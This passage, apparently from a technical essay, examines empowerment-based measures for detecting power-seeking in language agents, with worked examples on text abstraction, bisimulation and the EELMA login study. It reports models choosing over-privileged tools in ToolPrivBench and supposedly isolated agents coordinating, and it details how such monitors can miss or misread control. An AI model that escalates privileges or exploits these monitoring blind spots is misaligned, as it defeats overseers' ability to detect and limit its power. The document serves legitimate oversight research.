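Using pairwise judgements to sort texts into groups raises another difficulty. Sameness of state is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), but a classifier's judgements may not be. Kuhn and colleagues save time by comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group, which is safe if the judgements are transitive. If they aren't, the groups, and hence the empowerment score, can depend on the order in which the evaluator processes the replies.

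### Leaving the grouping to an embedding

EELMA doesn't assign texts to groups, so any grouping is implicit in which differences between texts its network discards. The coarsening inequality still applies to the true mutual information, because the 32 numbers that represent each text are a function of that text. But there is no list of groups to check whether the two deletions are in the same group.

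The choice of text encoder affects the result. Song and colleagues compared several encoders and ways of training them. An encoder left as published gave larger errors than one with a small set of added trainable weights (LoRA). Retraining part or all of the original encoder could make training collapse. Larger encoders generally did better, but MiniLM-L6-v2, a compact one, could do best. Song and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sentence embeddings matters more than their size.

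A difference of a few hundredths of a bit between two encoders' errors could be due to chance unless it persists over repeated training runs. EELMA's error on descriptions in a fixed format was 0.056 bits in Gridworld and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. On reworded text, its error was lower by 0.008 and 0.031 bits. Rewording cannot add information, so these apparent improvements probably reflect chance differences in training or in the text.

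Hoche and colleagues' results help explain why adaptation is beneficial. A general encoder may give two contradictory sentences almost the same embedding, and training can enlarge the small difference between them if that difference helps predict the future. In the two games, the useful differences were the positions of boxes and disks, so enlarging them brought the estimate closer to the truth. With tool replies, training would probably also enlarge the difference between two quoted commands, so an adapted encoder might preserve echoes better than a frozen one.

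On the test pairs, an unadapted encoder risks merging all texts that share a template, including those that report deletions, while an adapted encoder risks separating all texts that identify different actions, including error messages. The two games can't show which risk is greater, because their text contains no echoes.

### Extracting objects and their attributes

Another approach is to have a language model list the facts in each text, and then compare the lists. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents StateFactory, which turns an observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". StateFactory estimates how close an agent is to its goal by measuring how similar this list is to one describing the goal.

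A list like this works for the two test pairs. If it has one entry per file, with an attribute for whether the file exists, each deletion changes a different entry and neither error changes any. The list also leaves out the layout and phrasing of the message.

StateFactory as published might not do this, however, because its extractor reads the goal, the previous state and the agent's last action as well as the observation. The label is then a function of both the text and the action, f(O',A), which breaks the chain behind the coarsening inequality. Suppose the door is locked, every reply is "The door does not open", and the extractor adds the attribute "last tried: north" to its description of the door. The raw text scores 0 bits, but the extracted state scores 2 because the extractor has added an echo of the action that was not in the environment's reply.

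A subtler version of the error could occur if the agent typed a deletion command and the reply was vague. The extractor might assume that the command had worked and list the file as missing. The score would then include control that the agent had only tried to exercise.

Including the action helps Shen and colleagues keep track of objects that a short reply doesn't mention. They include the goal so that they can filter out details irrelevant to the task. Including the goal creates a second problem for an evaluator, because the same text can produce different states under different goals, and the discarded details may include the side effects the evaluator is interested in.

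Their results are good for their purpose, but they don't measure whether the extractor gives the same state to texts that describe the same state. They report a distance based on the correlation ρ between the predicted rewards and the true ones:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for perfect negative correlation. StateFactory's distance averaged 0.297 over five text environments, against 0.322 for the best method that gets the reward directly from a language model. For a single run, these distances would correspond to correlations of about 0.82 and 0.79.

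The more interesting comparison varies only the representation:

| What StateFactory compares with the goal | Distance | Equivalent correlation for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed observations | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| A text summary of the state | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| A list of objects | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| A list of objects with separate attributes | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Separating the facts evidently makes progress toward a goal easier to see. When "blue mug on the table" is a single phrase, a change in location has less effect on the similarity score because the colour stays the same. But an extractor could predict rewards perfectly while treating two states as the same when they differ only in whether payroll.txt exists, as long as no goal mentions payroll. It could also predict rewards well while giving each paraphrase a slightly different list of facts, because small differences have little effect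 on similarity scores, even though they change exact labels.

An evaluator could adapt the method by fixing the list of objects and attributes in advance and withholding the goal and the action. The previous state can stay as an input if the score conditions on it, since the new label then depends only on the text. As with any method that relies on text, the extracted list will be wrong if the text is false, for example if a tool replies "Deleted" when it has deleted nothing.

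### Keeping what the agent needs for its task

Writing the list by hand requires somebody to know what matters. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) use a search procedure to work this out instead. Their motivation is that language agents usually reread their whole history at every step, even though they no longer need most of it.

They replace the history with a summary that a short computer program updates at each step from the previous summary, the new observation and the last action. A language model proposes and revises candidate programs, and the search tests each one by running the agent with the summary in place of its history. A candidate must preserve at least 90% of the agent's success rate with its full history and use fewer tokens than a simple initial program. Among the programs that qualify, the search favours those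 that produce shorter summaries.

The summaries cut the text that the agent read by up to 71% in ALFWorld, a text environment of household tasks, and by up to 57% in ScienceWorld, a text environment of school science experiments. Over three evaluation runs, success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). For fetching and placing an object, the program kept the agent's location, the places already searched, the target's location, what the agent was holding, and whether it was searching or carrying. Chittepu and colleagues also tested the effect of hiding eight groups of fields from the agent, and success fell significantly for seven of them, by up to 36.1 points.

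The reduction varied by task. It was only 7% for placing two objects, and the input grew by 5% for a ScienceWorld task about forces. In both cases the program stayed close to a transcript of recent steps. Such a summary can retain the agent's commands. Because the program reads the last action directly, it can record a command even if the environment's reply doesn't repeat it. As with StateFactory, the coarsening inequality gives no guarantee here.

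The larger problem for measuring unintended power is that the criterion allows the program to discard anything that doesn't affect success at the assigned task. Unintended power consists largely of such things. Suppose the agent's task in the file example is to delete budget.txt. A sufficient summary may record only whether budget.txt is gone. Deleting payroll.txt then falls into the same group as the two errors, and the score is about 0.81 bits instead of 1.5. Being able to change passwords as well wouldn't raise the agent's score if its task didn't involve passwords.

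The criterion also depends on the agent, because it is based on what a particular model needs to know to succeed. A model that needs fewer reminders may get a coarser state, and the evaluator would then be comparing two agents using different definitions of state. Chittepu and colleagues also deliberately allow the agent to act differently than it did with the full history, as long as it doesn't succeed much less often.

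Some older kinds of abstraction are stricter. One kind merges two states only if they give the same immediate reward and lead to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. This would suit an evaluator better if, instead of the same reward, it required the same values for the variables the evaluator wants to protect, such as files, permissions and accounts. Two texts would then share a label only if those variables matched now and would respond in the same way to later actions.

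Task-sufficient summaries could still help as half of a comparison. If the task-based grouping g only merges groups of a broader grouping f, the chain rule gives

I(A;f(O')) = I(A;g(O')) + I(A;f(O')|g(O')).

In the file example, 0.81 of the 1.5 bits of control are relevant to the task and 0.69 are not. A safety evaluator would want to examine the 0.69 bits, which a task-sufficient summary alone would leave out.

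### Measuring how far apart outcomes are

All of these methods determine only whether two texts describe the same state, and mutual information then treats every difference alike. Researchers who train robots without task rewards have found this a problem in practice. In *skill discovery*, a robot receives a random code Z at the start of each run and learns to behave differently for different codes. Many methods reward the robot for increasing I(S;Z), the mutual information between the code and the states it visits. The code has the same role as the action in empowerment.

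Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation of the states. Suppose a robot has two skills, chosen equally often, that leave its hand in two different places. The mutual information is 1 bit whether the places are a metre or a millimetre apart, as long as a detector can distinguish them. This is the maximum reward, so training does not push the places further apart. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, add that neural networks easily detect minor numerical differences, so the resulting skills often differ only minutely. In a simulation with an arm and a movable object, earlier methods learned to vary the arm's position but not the object's.

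Two error messages that differ only in the command they quote are as similar as two hand positions a millimetre apart. If every distinct text counts as a separate state, this small difference adds as many bits to the empowerment estimate as deleting a payroll would.

One response is to measure how far apart the outcomes are. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) replaces the comparison inside mutual information with the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total cost of turning one distribution into another when moving probability further costs more. The two distributions are the actual pairs of state and code and the pairs one would get if the two were independent. *METRA* (2023) writes the measure as

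I_W(S;Z) = max over f of [average of f(s,z) over actual pairs − average of f(s,z) over independent pairs],

where f is now a scoring function that may not differ between two pairs by more than the distance between them. The limit on f is what makes distance matter. If two outcomes are close together, no permitted f can give them very different scores, however easily a detector could tell them apart.

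For the two-skill robot, the measure is half the distance between the places, as long as changing the code counts as a greater distance than moving the hand. This gives 0.5 metres for places a metre apart and 0.5 millimetres for places a millimetre apart. Because the result is now a distance and not a number of bits, the evaluator can't use it in the identity that separates control from the surface term.

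The result now depends on the distance between texts. If any two different strings are 1 apart, the measure gives 1/2 both for a choice between the two error messages and for a choice between the two deletions. This distance depends only on whether two texts differ, so the measure treats echoes just as mutual information does.

Other simple distances can be worse. If distance is the number of changed characters, two replies that each quote 500 characters of nonsense can be hundreds of characters apart, while giving every user access to a private file might change four characters of a directory listing. Straight-line distance has caused a similar problem in robotics. Park and colleagues found that it treats the coordinates of the arm and the object alike, so a robot can earn a large reward by waving its arm.

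Park and colleagues instead base distance on rarity. They train a model to predict the next state, and count a transition as long if the model assigns it a low probability given the robot's current skills. Once the robot can move its arm at will, arm movements become predictable and bring little reward, so the robot starts interacting with the object. This worked for pushing objects in simulation, but it would work badly on raw text. A reply that quotes a random string of 20 tokens is extremely improbable, so a rarity-based distance could count it among the agent's longest transitions.

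In *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, a person decides which differences between states count by writing a prompt. A language model describes each state according to the prompt, an encoder embeds the descriptions, and the distance between two states is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings. States with identical descriptions are therefore at distance 0, even if they differ in other ways. In one experiment with four objects, the prompt led a robot arm to learn skills that moved only the edible ones. In another, the descriptions mentioned only the gap between the arm and a cube until the cube moved, and after that only how far the cube had moved.

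A prompt limited to which files exist could therefore put the two error messages at distance 0, as a good extractor would. The deletions might still be hard to tell apart. If the encoder resembled the one that Hoche and colleagues tested, two contradictory descriptions would be only about 0.09 apart, and small variations in phrasing might change the distance nearly as much as the loss of a different file.

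A distance also requires more judgement from the evaluator than a grouping does. The evaluator must decide how much further the loss of the payroll is from the normal state than the loss of a draft, and reasonable people could disagree. But a distance can represent degrees, such as the difference between a database with one altered field and an empty one, which a grouping treats as two equally distinct outcomes.

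More recent work suggests that even for robots, no general-purpose distance has settled which differences between states matter. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods based on mutual information and methods based on distance can both produce skills that are easy to distinguish but hard to interpret, because a complex body can vary in many ways without doing anything meaningful. It also argues that language descriptions become increasingly impractical as the number of joints grows. In its method, robots compete in simple games, so that winning determines which movements are worth learning, and the network that distinguishes skills receives information only about the robot's own body. An evaluator who used these games would again be judging the agent by a task, and limiting the network's input is itself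 a state abstraction chosen by hand.

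## When a difference in wording is a real effect

Suppose an agent keeps a notes file, and an evaluator counts only the budget and payroll files as outcomes. Writing "delete budget.txt tomorrow" and writing "delete payroll.txt tomorrow" at first count as the same outcome, because neither file has changed. But if the agent reopens the note the next day and follows it, the wording determines which file is deleted.

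### Equivalent futures

One way to allow for this is to compare what can happen after each text. An evaluator may merge two texts if every later course of action leads from both to the same distribution over the variables of interest, within a chosen horizon. Write x and y for the texts, π for a course of action, h for the horizon and V₀, V₁, …, V_h for the values of those variables now and at each later step. The criterion is

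P(V₀, …, V_h | x, π) = P(V₀, …, V_h | y, π) for every π.

V₀ distinguishes texts that report different facts about the present, such as two messages confirming different deletions, while the later terms distinguish texts that lead to different facts. If the agent picks one of four notes with equal probability, each naming a different file to delete, then on the day it writes the note, its choice carries 0 bits of information about the files. After it follows the note, its choice carries 2 bits, because the missing file identifies which note it picked.

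The criterion is close to *bisimulation*, the strict grouping in the previous section that puts states together only if they have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group under every action. The idea comes from the study of concurrent programs, and *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) gives the version for decision processes. Because the definition depends on the groups it defines, the standard algorithm starts with all states in one group and keeps splitting until every group satisfies the definition. The algorithm in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) is convenient for an evaluator because it accepts any initial grouping, such as grouping states by which files exist, and splits it no more than necessary.

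Bisimulation correctly treats independent paraphrases as equivalent. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) describes adding an exact copy of a grid world, with the agent landing in either copy at random on every move. This doubles the number of states, but the two copies of a cell have the same future, so bisimulation groups them together. It groups two random wordings of "The door does not open" for the same reason.

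### Which later actions to consider

The result for the notes file depends on what "every later course of action" includes:

| Courses of action considered | Notes the agent never reopens | Notes the agent reopens and follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists of commands | Merge | Merge |
| Any plan that can react to what the agent reads | Keep apart | Keep apart |
| Only the agent's actual policy | Merge | Keep apart |

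In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup group states by reward and treat two states in a group as equivalent if every fixed sequence of actions gives the same distribution over later rewards and groups. They prove that bisimilar states always pass this test, but that some states that pass are not bisimilar. In their counterexample, a random choice happens one step earlier from one state than from the other.

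A constructed example shows why it can matter when a choice is made. A server will delete one of two backups tonight, chosen at random. It has either made the choice already or will make it at midnight. An agent that follows a fixed list of actions can copy one backup in advance, and in both cases it saves the right one half the time. If the choice has already been made, an agent that can look it up saves the right one every time.

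Fixed lists also miss the effect of notes. The command "delete budget.txt" removes the same file whatever the note contains, so the notes look equivalent even if the agent always obeys them. (This assumes that no command runs the note as a program.)

Allowing any plan that reacts to text has the opposite problem. One can always invent a plan that deletes payroll.txt if the note begins with a certain word, so any difference in wording counts as real if the agent could read it again. If the agent's prompt contains the whole conversation, even differences between the nonsense commands quoted in old error messages count.

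Castro's alternative is *on-policy* bisimulation, which compares states only under the policy the agent follows. He introduced it because ordinary bisimulation considers all actions, including ones the agent would never take. On-policy bisimulation fits effective empowerment, which also describes actual behaviour, and it gives the natural answer for both notes files. But that answer applies only to one agent in one setting, since new instructions could lead the same agent to open a file it had always ignored.

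Experiments with agent memory suggest that stored text often affects later behaviour. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, saved finished tasks with the agents' outputs and retrieved the most similar records as examples for new tasks. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the new output also tended to resemble the old one, including any mistakes. An agent that answered questions about hospital records was right 13% of the time when it kept every record, and 39% when it kept only those whose output matched the correct answer. For an agent that classified network attacks, accuracy rose only from 60% to 63%. The two memories also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the records contained.

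### People, programs and other agents as readers

The notes file affects the world through the agent itself, but wording can also have an effect through other readers. Suppose an agent asks a manager for access to the payroll folder. It can write "Could I have access to the payroll folder?" or "I need access to the payroll folder by noon or nobody gets paid." The manager agrees 20% of the time to the first and 60% of the time to the second. If the agent sends each message half the time, its choice of wording carries about 0.12 bits about whether it gets access. A raw-text score that included the sent message would overstate this effect at 1 bit, while a method that groups messages by what they request would miss it and give 0.

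The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on a program. Leaving out one closing bracket can stop a backup script from running, while consistently renaming all its variables can change hundreds of characters without affecting the backups. The effect here depends on how the parser interprets the text, and an evaluator can run the parser to check.

Posts on the unread blog from the dispute over POWER can be merged as long as the blog itself is not a variable of interest. Once the blog has readers, two posts must be kept separate if they lead people to do different things that the evaluator cares about. Many people may read a post without changing what they do, so having readers isn't enough by itself. Software also counts as a reader. If a search engine copies a post and another agent later retrieves it, the post has a reader, though its author may never know.

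Messages between agents are easy to overlook because the sender's own files may stay the same. Suppose one agent picks file 1 or file 2 with equal probability and tells a second agent to delete it. The second agent deletes that file 90% of the time and the other file 10% of the time. The sender's choice then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the second agent's files and none about the sender's own. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files around the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. An evaluator who measures each agent's effect only on its own workspace would count such messages as surface variation.

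### When the document is the environment

In these cases, text matters because of what it does to something else. In writing and programming, the text may itself be what someone is trying to change. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant that suggests code while a person writes a program. They aim to increase the person's empowerment, not the assistant's. The state is the program so far, the action is the person's next token, and the outcome is the future text. They use the bound

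I(next token; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far).

They estimate the right-hand side from the probability a language model assigns to the token the person wrote. If that token was easy to predict, writing it gave the person little influence over what came next. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop when the person has a real choice.

To create training examples, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points. From each cut, they take the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold they choose. In their simulations η was 0.32, so the continuation's probability had to be above about 80%. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and then stop.

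If the future text still contains the token, the token identifies the action and the bound becomes an equality. The empowerment then equals the entropy of the person's choice, as it does for an agent whose observation quotes its whole action. But here the token is part of the program the person is building, so it counts as an outcome even if it has no effect elsewhere.

This also means that two equivalent programs count as two outcomes, since nothing in the training method merges them. In a constructed example, a programmer is equally likely to name a loop counter i, j, k or n, and later equally likely to write "<" or "<=" in the loop condition. The name is worth 2 bits and the comparison 1 bit. If the outcome were what the program does, the name would be worth 0 bits, and the comparison would still be worth 1 bit if the two versions behave differently.

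Ellis and colleagues do merge programs when they evaluate the assistant. Their Pass@1 metric is the share of problems for which the finished program passes every test case, so the counter's name makes no difference. But this grouping is much coarser than equivalence, because a program that fails one test counts the same as one that doesn't run, and two passing programs may behave differently on inputs the tests leave out.

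The better grouping depends on which variables matter. A colleague who has to maintain the code may care about the names, but a user who only sees the output won't. Counting text is less of a problem for this assistant than for a measure of power, because a mistake may only make it stop before a trivial choice. In a study with 18 participants, 78% preferred it to an untrained assistant whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens. Its suggestions averaged 44 characters, compared with 82 for the untrained assistant, so participants may have preferred it partly because its suggestions were shorter. The study didn't test whether token entropy tracks control over what a program does.

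### The missing model of consequences

Applying the criterion seems to require knowing what the manager will answer, whether the agent will reopen its notes and which agents will obey a message. An evaluator who knew all this would have little need for an empowerment score. Research on bisimulation supports this objection. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* notes that exact grouping often requires solving the full decision problem first. Castro points out that the standard methods need a list of every state. Ferns and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of states. That is manageable for a small table, but there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is too many to list.

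Ferns and colleagues warn that when the probabilities are estimated from samples, a small error can make equivalent states look different, because the definition requires exact equality. They propose measuring the distance between states and merging those within a chosen tolerance. However, *MICo* (2021) reports that sample-based methods for computing this distance are generally biased. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, by Even-Dar and Mansour, shows that even with a complete model, finding the smallest model equivalent to it within a tolerance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

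A tolerance can also give inconsistent groups. If three wordings of a request succeed 20%, 24% and 28% of the time and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the 24% wording matches the other two, which don't match each other.

The objection shows that an evaluator can rarely prove that two texts are equivalent. Showing that they differ is easier, because one course of action with different results is enough. If the environment can be copied, the evaluator can pause a run, replace one text with the other, and let the same agent continue many times from each version. Large effects will show up quickly, but small ones take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a file disappears in 12% of runs instead of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 3,800 runs of each version. People are harder to test this way, because someone who has read one version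 of an email can't read the other as if they hadn't seen the first.

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need predictions. If access logs show that nothing opened a note after the agent wrote it, and the note didn't affect anything in another way, such as by filling the disk, its wording had no effect during that run. If the files are available at the end of the run, the evaluator can measure, without grouping any texts, how much the agent's earlier actions determined them. The evaluator needs the full criterion mainly when the transcript ends before the consequences occur, or when text is the only evidence of them.

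### How far ahead to look

Suppose an agent saves a backup script at noon, and the script runs at midnight. A working script and one with a missing bracket are equivalent over a one-hour horizon but not over a one-day horizon. A short horizon also hides the effects of wording in notes that the agent reopens next week and in requests that the manager answers tomorrow.

Extending the horizon can split groups of texts but never merge them, because two texts that give the same distribution over the next ten steps must also give the same distribution over the first five. Texts that match over five steps may still differ by the tenth, since a longer horizon gives people more chances to find an old message and act on its exact words.

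In a constructed example, an engineer has a 1% chance each hour of reading an old log entry for the first time. One wording leads the engineer to delete a file, and the other doesn't. The probability that the file is missing differs between the wordings by 1 percentage point after one hour, 21 after a day and more than 99.9 after 30 days. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the evaluator would merge the two entries for horizons of up to five hours and separate them for longer ones. An evaluator that required exact equality would separate them even at one hour. Many stored texts have some small chance of being read by someone who would act differently depending on the wording, so a very long horizon may leave almost nothing to merge.

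Giving less weight to later steps doesn't avoid the choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, EELMA looks more than 30 steps ahead only about 4% of the time. An effect that first appears after that will barely change the score, even if it is permanent.

A sensible horizon therefore depends on when the text is likely to be used, such as when a script is next scheduled to run or when the manager usually replies. If these delays vary, the evaluator can calculate the score at several horizons. If an agent's control over the files is 0 bits after an hour and 2 bits after a day, something it left behind took effect in between, and the evaluator can look for the note, script or message responsible.

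## How the choice of states changes a verdict of power-seeking

Consider an invented example with two customer-service agents that act through tool calls. Agent X can't format its calls correctly. It chooses uniformly among eight invalid calls, and each error message quotes the call that caused it. Agent Y chooses uniformly among four valid operations with different results: cancelling an order, refunding an order, granting itself administrator rights, and giving up its own right to edit orders. An evaluator wants to know which agent has more power over the company's systems, and whether either of them is seeking it. The effective empowerment of each agent, in bits, depends on what counts as an outcome:

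| What counts as an outcome | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each distinct text | 3 | 2 |
| The state of the database | 0 | 2 |
| Permissions only | 0 | 1.5 |
| Everything, in one group | 0 | 0 |

The agents behave identically in every row. X leads on raw text because eight equally likely error messages carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits about its calls, but none of those calls changes the database. Y scores 1.5 bits on permissions because cancelling and refunding both leave permissions as they were, so they merge into one outcome with probability 1/2. (If the database stored failed requests, X would have 3 bits in that row too.)

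An evaluator who defined states by raw text would watch X more closely, one who defined them by permissions would watch Y, and one who merged all states into one would watch neither. The first of these might have happened in the retail part of τ-bench, where invalid calls seem to have raised the smaller models' scores.

### Why Y's score does not show seeking

Y can change permissions, but its score of 1.5 bits is not evidence that it seeks more of them. If its fourth operation gave it access to the payroll instead of removing a right, the score would still be 1.5 bits, because mutual information does not depend on whether the outcomes widen or narrow the agent's later options. Y may also have carried out each operation because a manager asked for it.

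Effective empowerment can fall as an agent seeks power more consistently. If Y granted itself administrator rights at every opportunity, its actions would no longer vary, so its effective empowerment would be 0 bits under every abstraction in the table.

To detect power-seeking, an evaluator must give the agent a choice, like the one in the corridor between the open room and the locked one. Suppose Y must cancel an order and has two equally quick and reliable ways to do it. One uses a right it already has. The other also gives it administrator rights, which it keeps. Afterwards, Y can produce four distinct results in the database if it took the first route (2 bits of empowerment) and 64 if it took the second (6 bits). An agent that doesn't care about the extra rights should take each route about half the time. If Y takes the administrator route in 90 of 100 trials, it prefers something about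 that route. The evaluator can then make that route slower, to see how much time Y will give up for it, or remove the lasting rights, to see whether the preference disappears.

The evaluator still needs a state abstraction to decide which option is more powerful. Suppose an agent chooses between an administrator console with 64 distinct operations and a dead terminal that repeats back any string of 20 tokens. If the state is the raw text, the terminal offers about 312 bits of empowerment and the console only 6, so an agent that always picks the console would appear to avoid power. If the state is a log of every command, two options that accept equally many commands look equally powerful, as in the dispute over POWER, and no choice between them could count as power-seeking.

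### Choices between tools with different privileges

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models choices of roughly this kind. Each of the 544 scenarios in their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, which skips the usual validation. The lower-privilege tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to privilege. A run counts as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

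Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 picked a higher-privilege tool 5 times on its first call, 13 times after trying one lower-privilege tool, and 35 times after trying two. An agent attracted to privilege should pick such a tool on its first call, so this pattern looks more like an agent trying to finish a blocked task.

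*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, supports that reading. It ran the same scenarios on eight models, with a note added to each tool's description giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. Over-privileged choices fell on every model that made them at a measurable rate, by up to 19.3 percentage points. A note in the same format about response times had no such effect. If the models had been drawn to privilege, pointing it out should have led them to choose the powerful tools more often.

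On most models, though, the privilege note mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count this late escalation, even though a second call to an ordinary tool would have succeeded. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also report how often a model chose a higher-privilege tool first and how often it used one at all. An agent can look restrained on one measure but not on another.

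*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of over-privilege, describes some mundane reasons why models pick a broad tool. Models preferred tools with fewer required arguments. They also assumed that requests about several items needed a tool that reaches across resources, even when using a narrow one repeatedly would have been enough.

Using power also differs from gaining it. An agent that writes directly to the employee database uses more authority than the task needs, but it had access to the same tool before and still has it afterwards. Choosing an option shows power-seeking only if the option gives the agent power it didn't already have, as the administrator route does for Y.

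Even ranking the tools takes judgement. An independent rater who labelled 150 tools as "read", "write" or "administer" agreed with Parkinson and colleagues on 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where Parkinson and colleagues had chosen "write".

### The login study

Song and colleagues applied EELMA to a case in which an agent did gain access. They turned off WebArena's automatic login for a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could start its task.

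GPT-4o, a model from 2024, logged in during 137 of 182 runs (75%) when it had a memory of one previous step. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory did not log in during any of its 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory also never logged in, but it had only 20 runs.

Song and colleagues calculated a score for each time GPT-4o with memory typed a username or password, then averaged the scores within each run and across runs. Valid entries had a mean of 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits (p < 0.001). For passwords alone, the means were 0.154 and −0.112 bits (p < 0.001). For usernames alone, valid entries scored 0.204 bits higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32).

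They also report averages over individual entries, in which runs with many entries have more weight:

| Entry | Number of entries | Mean score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

With only 22 invalid usernames, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Part of the gap in the combined comparison comes from which box the agent was typing in, because usernames scored higher than passwords among both valid and invalid entries, and they make up 65% of the valid entries but only 8% of the invalid ones. The comparison between valid and invalid passwords avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the score rises when a login succeeds.

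### New access or new page text

A valid password opens the administration panel, and it also replaces the login form with a page of different text. Since EELMA receives only text, either change could explain the higher score.

Valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords, even though a username opens nothing without the password, so the score doesn't simply follow access. Song and colleagues point out that the agent types the username first and gains nothing from it if the password is wrong. This may explain why the gap between valid and invalid usernames was unclear, but not why usernames scored so high. Typing a username may already indicate that the agent is about to log in, so that the password adds little. The score may also reflect an echo of what the agent typed, because login forms usually display the username and hide the password. The study doesn't distinguish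 between these two explanations.

The definition of the score for a single action raises a further problem. With o, a and o⁺ again standing for the current text, the action and the later text, EELMA's target is

average over futures that follow a of log₂ [p(o⁺|o,a) / p(o⁺|o)].

This measures how far the future after the action differs from the future expected from the agent's usual behaviour at that point. It is never negative, and success does not in itself raise it. In a constructed version of the study, the agent types all 509 passwords at the same login page, where a valid password always leads to the panel and an invalid one never does. About 48% of the entries are valid, so a valid password scores log₂(1/0.48), or about 1.06 bits. An invalid one scores about 0.94 bits, because it is almost as informative about what the agent will see next.

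Retries can separate the two scores. If half of the failures lead to a successful login before the evaluator samples the future, the scores become about 0.43 bits for valid passwords and 0.19 for invalid ones. The gap that Song and colleagues found could therefore be a real property of the agent's runs, but the negative means must come from estimation error. The constructed version also raises a worry for monitoring. An agent that typed the right password every time would score 0 bits for that entry, because there would be no other behaviour at that page to compare it with.

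An evaluator could record which pages the session may open and which records it may change, before and after each login. Comparing these permissions would show when access grew and by how much, regardless of EELMA's score. The evaluator could also have the agent log in to two accounts with similar pages, one read-only and one with full rights. If EELMA gave both logins the same score, that score would reflect the pages and not the rights behind them.

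They would not show that the agent was seeking access, because in this study it had to log in to do its assigned tasks, and its instructions included the address of the page with the credentials. A test of whether the agent seeks access would also include tasks it could complete on the public shop, and measure how often it logged in anyway.

Song and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that "high empowerment does not necessarily mean that the agent is power-seeking", and propose EELMA for preliminary screening. They are less cautious in the caption to their login results, where they write that effective empowerment can detect "pivotal power-seeking behaviors". The project page *EELMA* also goes further than the appendix, listing a practical system for monitoring power-seeking among the expected benefits. The login study supports screening at most, since it shows higher scores for only one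 kind of influential action, which the task required.

### Four checks on a text-based score

An evaluator can test whether a score depends on control of the environment or on echoes. The table gives the predicted results, using X and Y as examples.

| Check | If the score measures control | If the score measures echoes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent where no action changes anything | 0 bits | Above 0 (3 bits for X) |
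| Describe the same states in new words | No change | No change if the quoted commands remain |
| Mask quoted commands and previous-action fields | No change (Y stays at 2 bits) | A fall (X goes from 3 bits to 0) |
| Score several abstractions fixed in advance | Y leads on database state and permissions | X leads on raw text only |

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports related checks in a small simulated world where empowerment could be calculated exactly. When the agent had only one available action, its empowerment was correctly 0 bits. In another test, an outside schedule drove the changes. Empowerment was 0 bits when the schedule was treated as part of the environment, but 1 bit when it was mistakenly treated as the agent's choice. An evaluator of language agents could make the same mistake if a transcript listed the commands of a nightly maintenance job as the agent's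 own.

The version of the check that matters most for language agents, in which many commands are possible but none has any effect, remains a proposal. The closest case in Song and colleagues' work is a grid in which immovable boxes confine the agent to two squares. The agent's score there was very low, but its moves still had some effect. The inactive environment must also keep the original style of reply, because if it answered "OK" to everything, a score that counts echoes as control would pass too. The check also can't detect control that the score misses, because an abstraction that puts everything in one group always passes.

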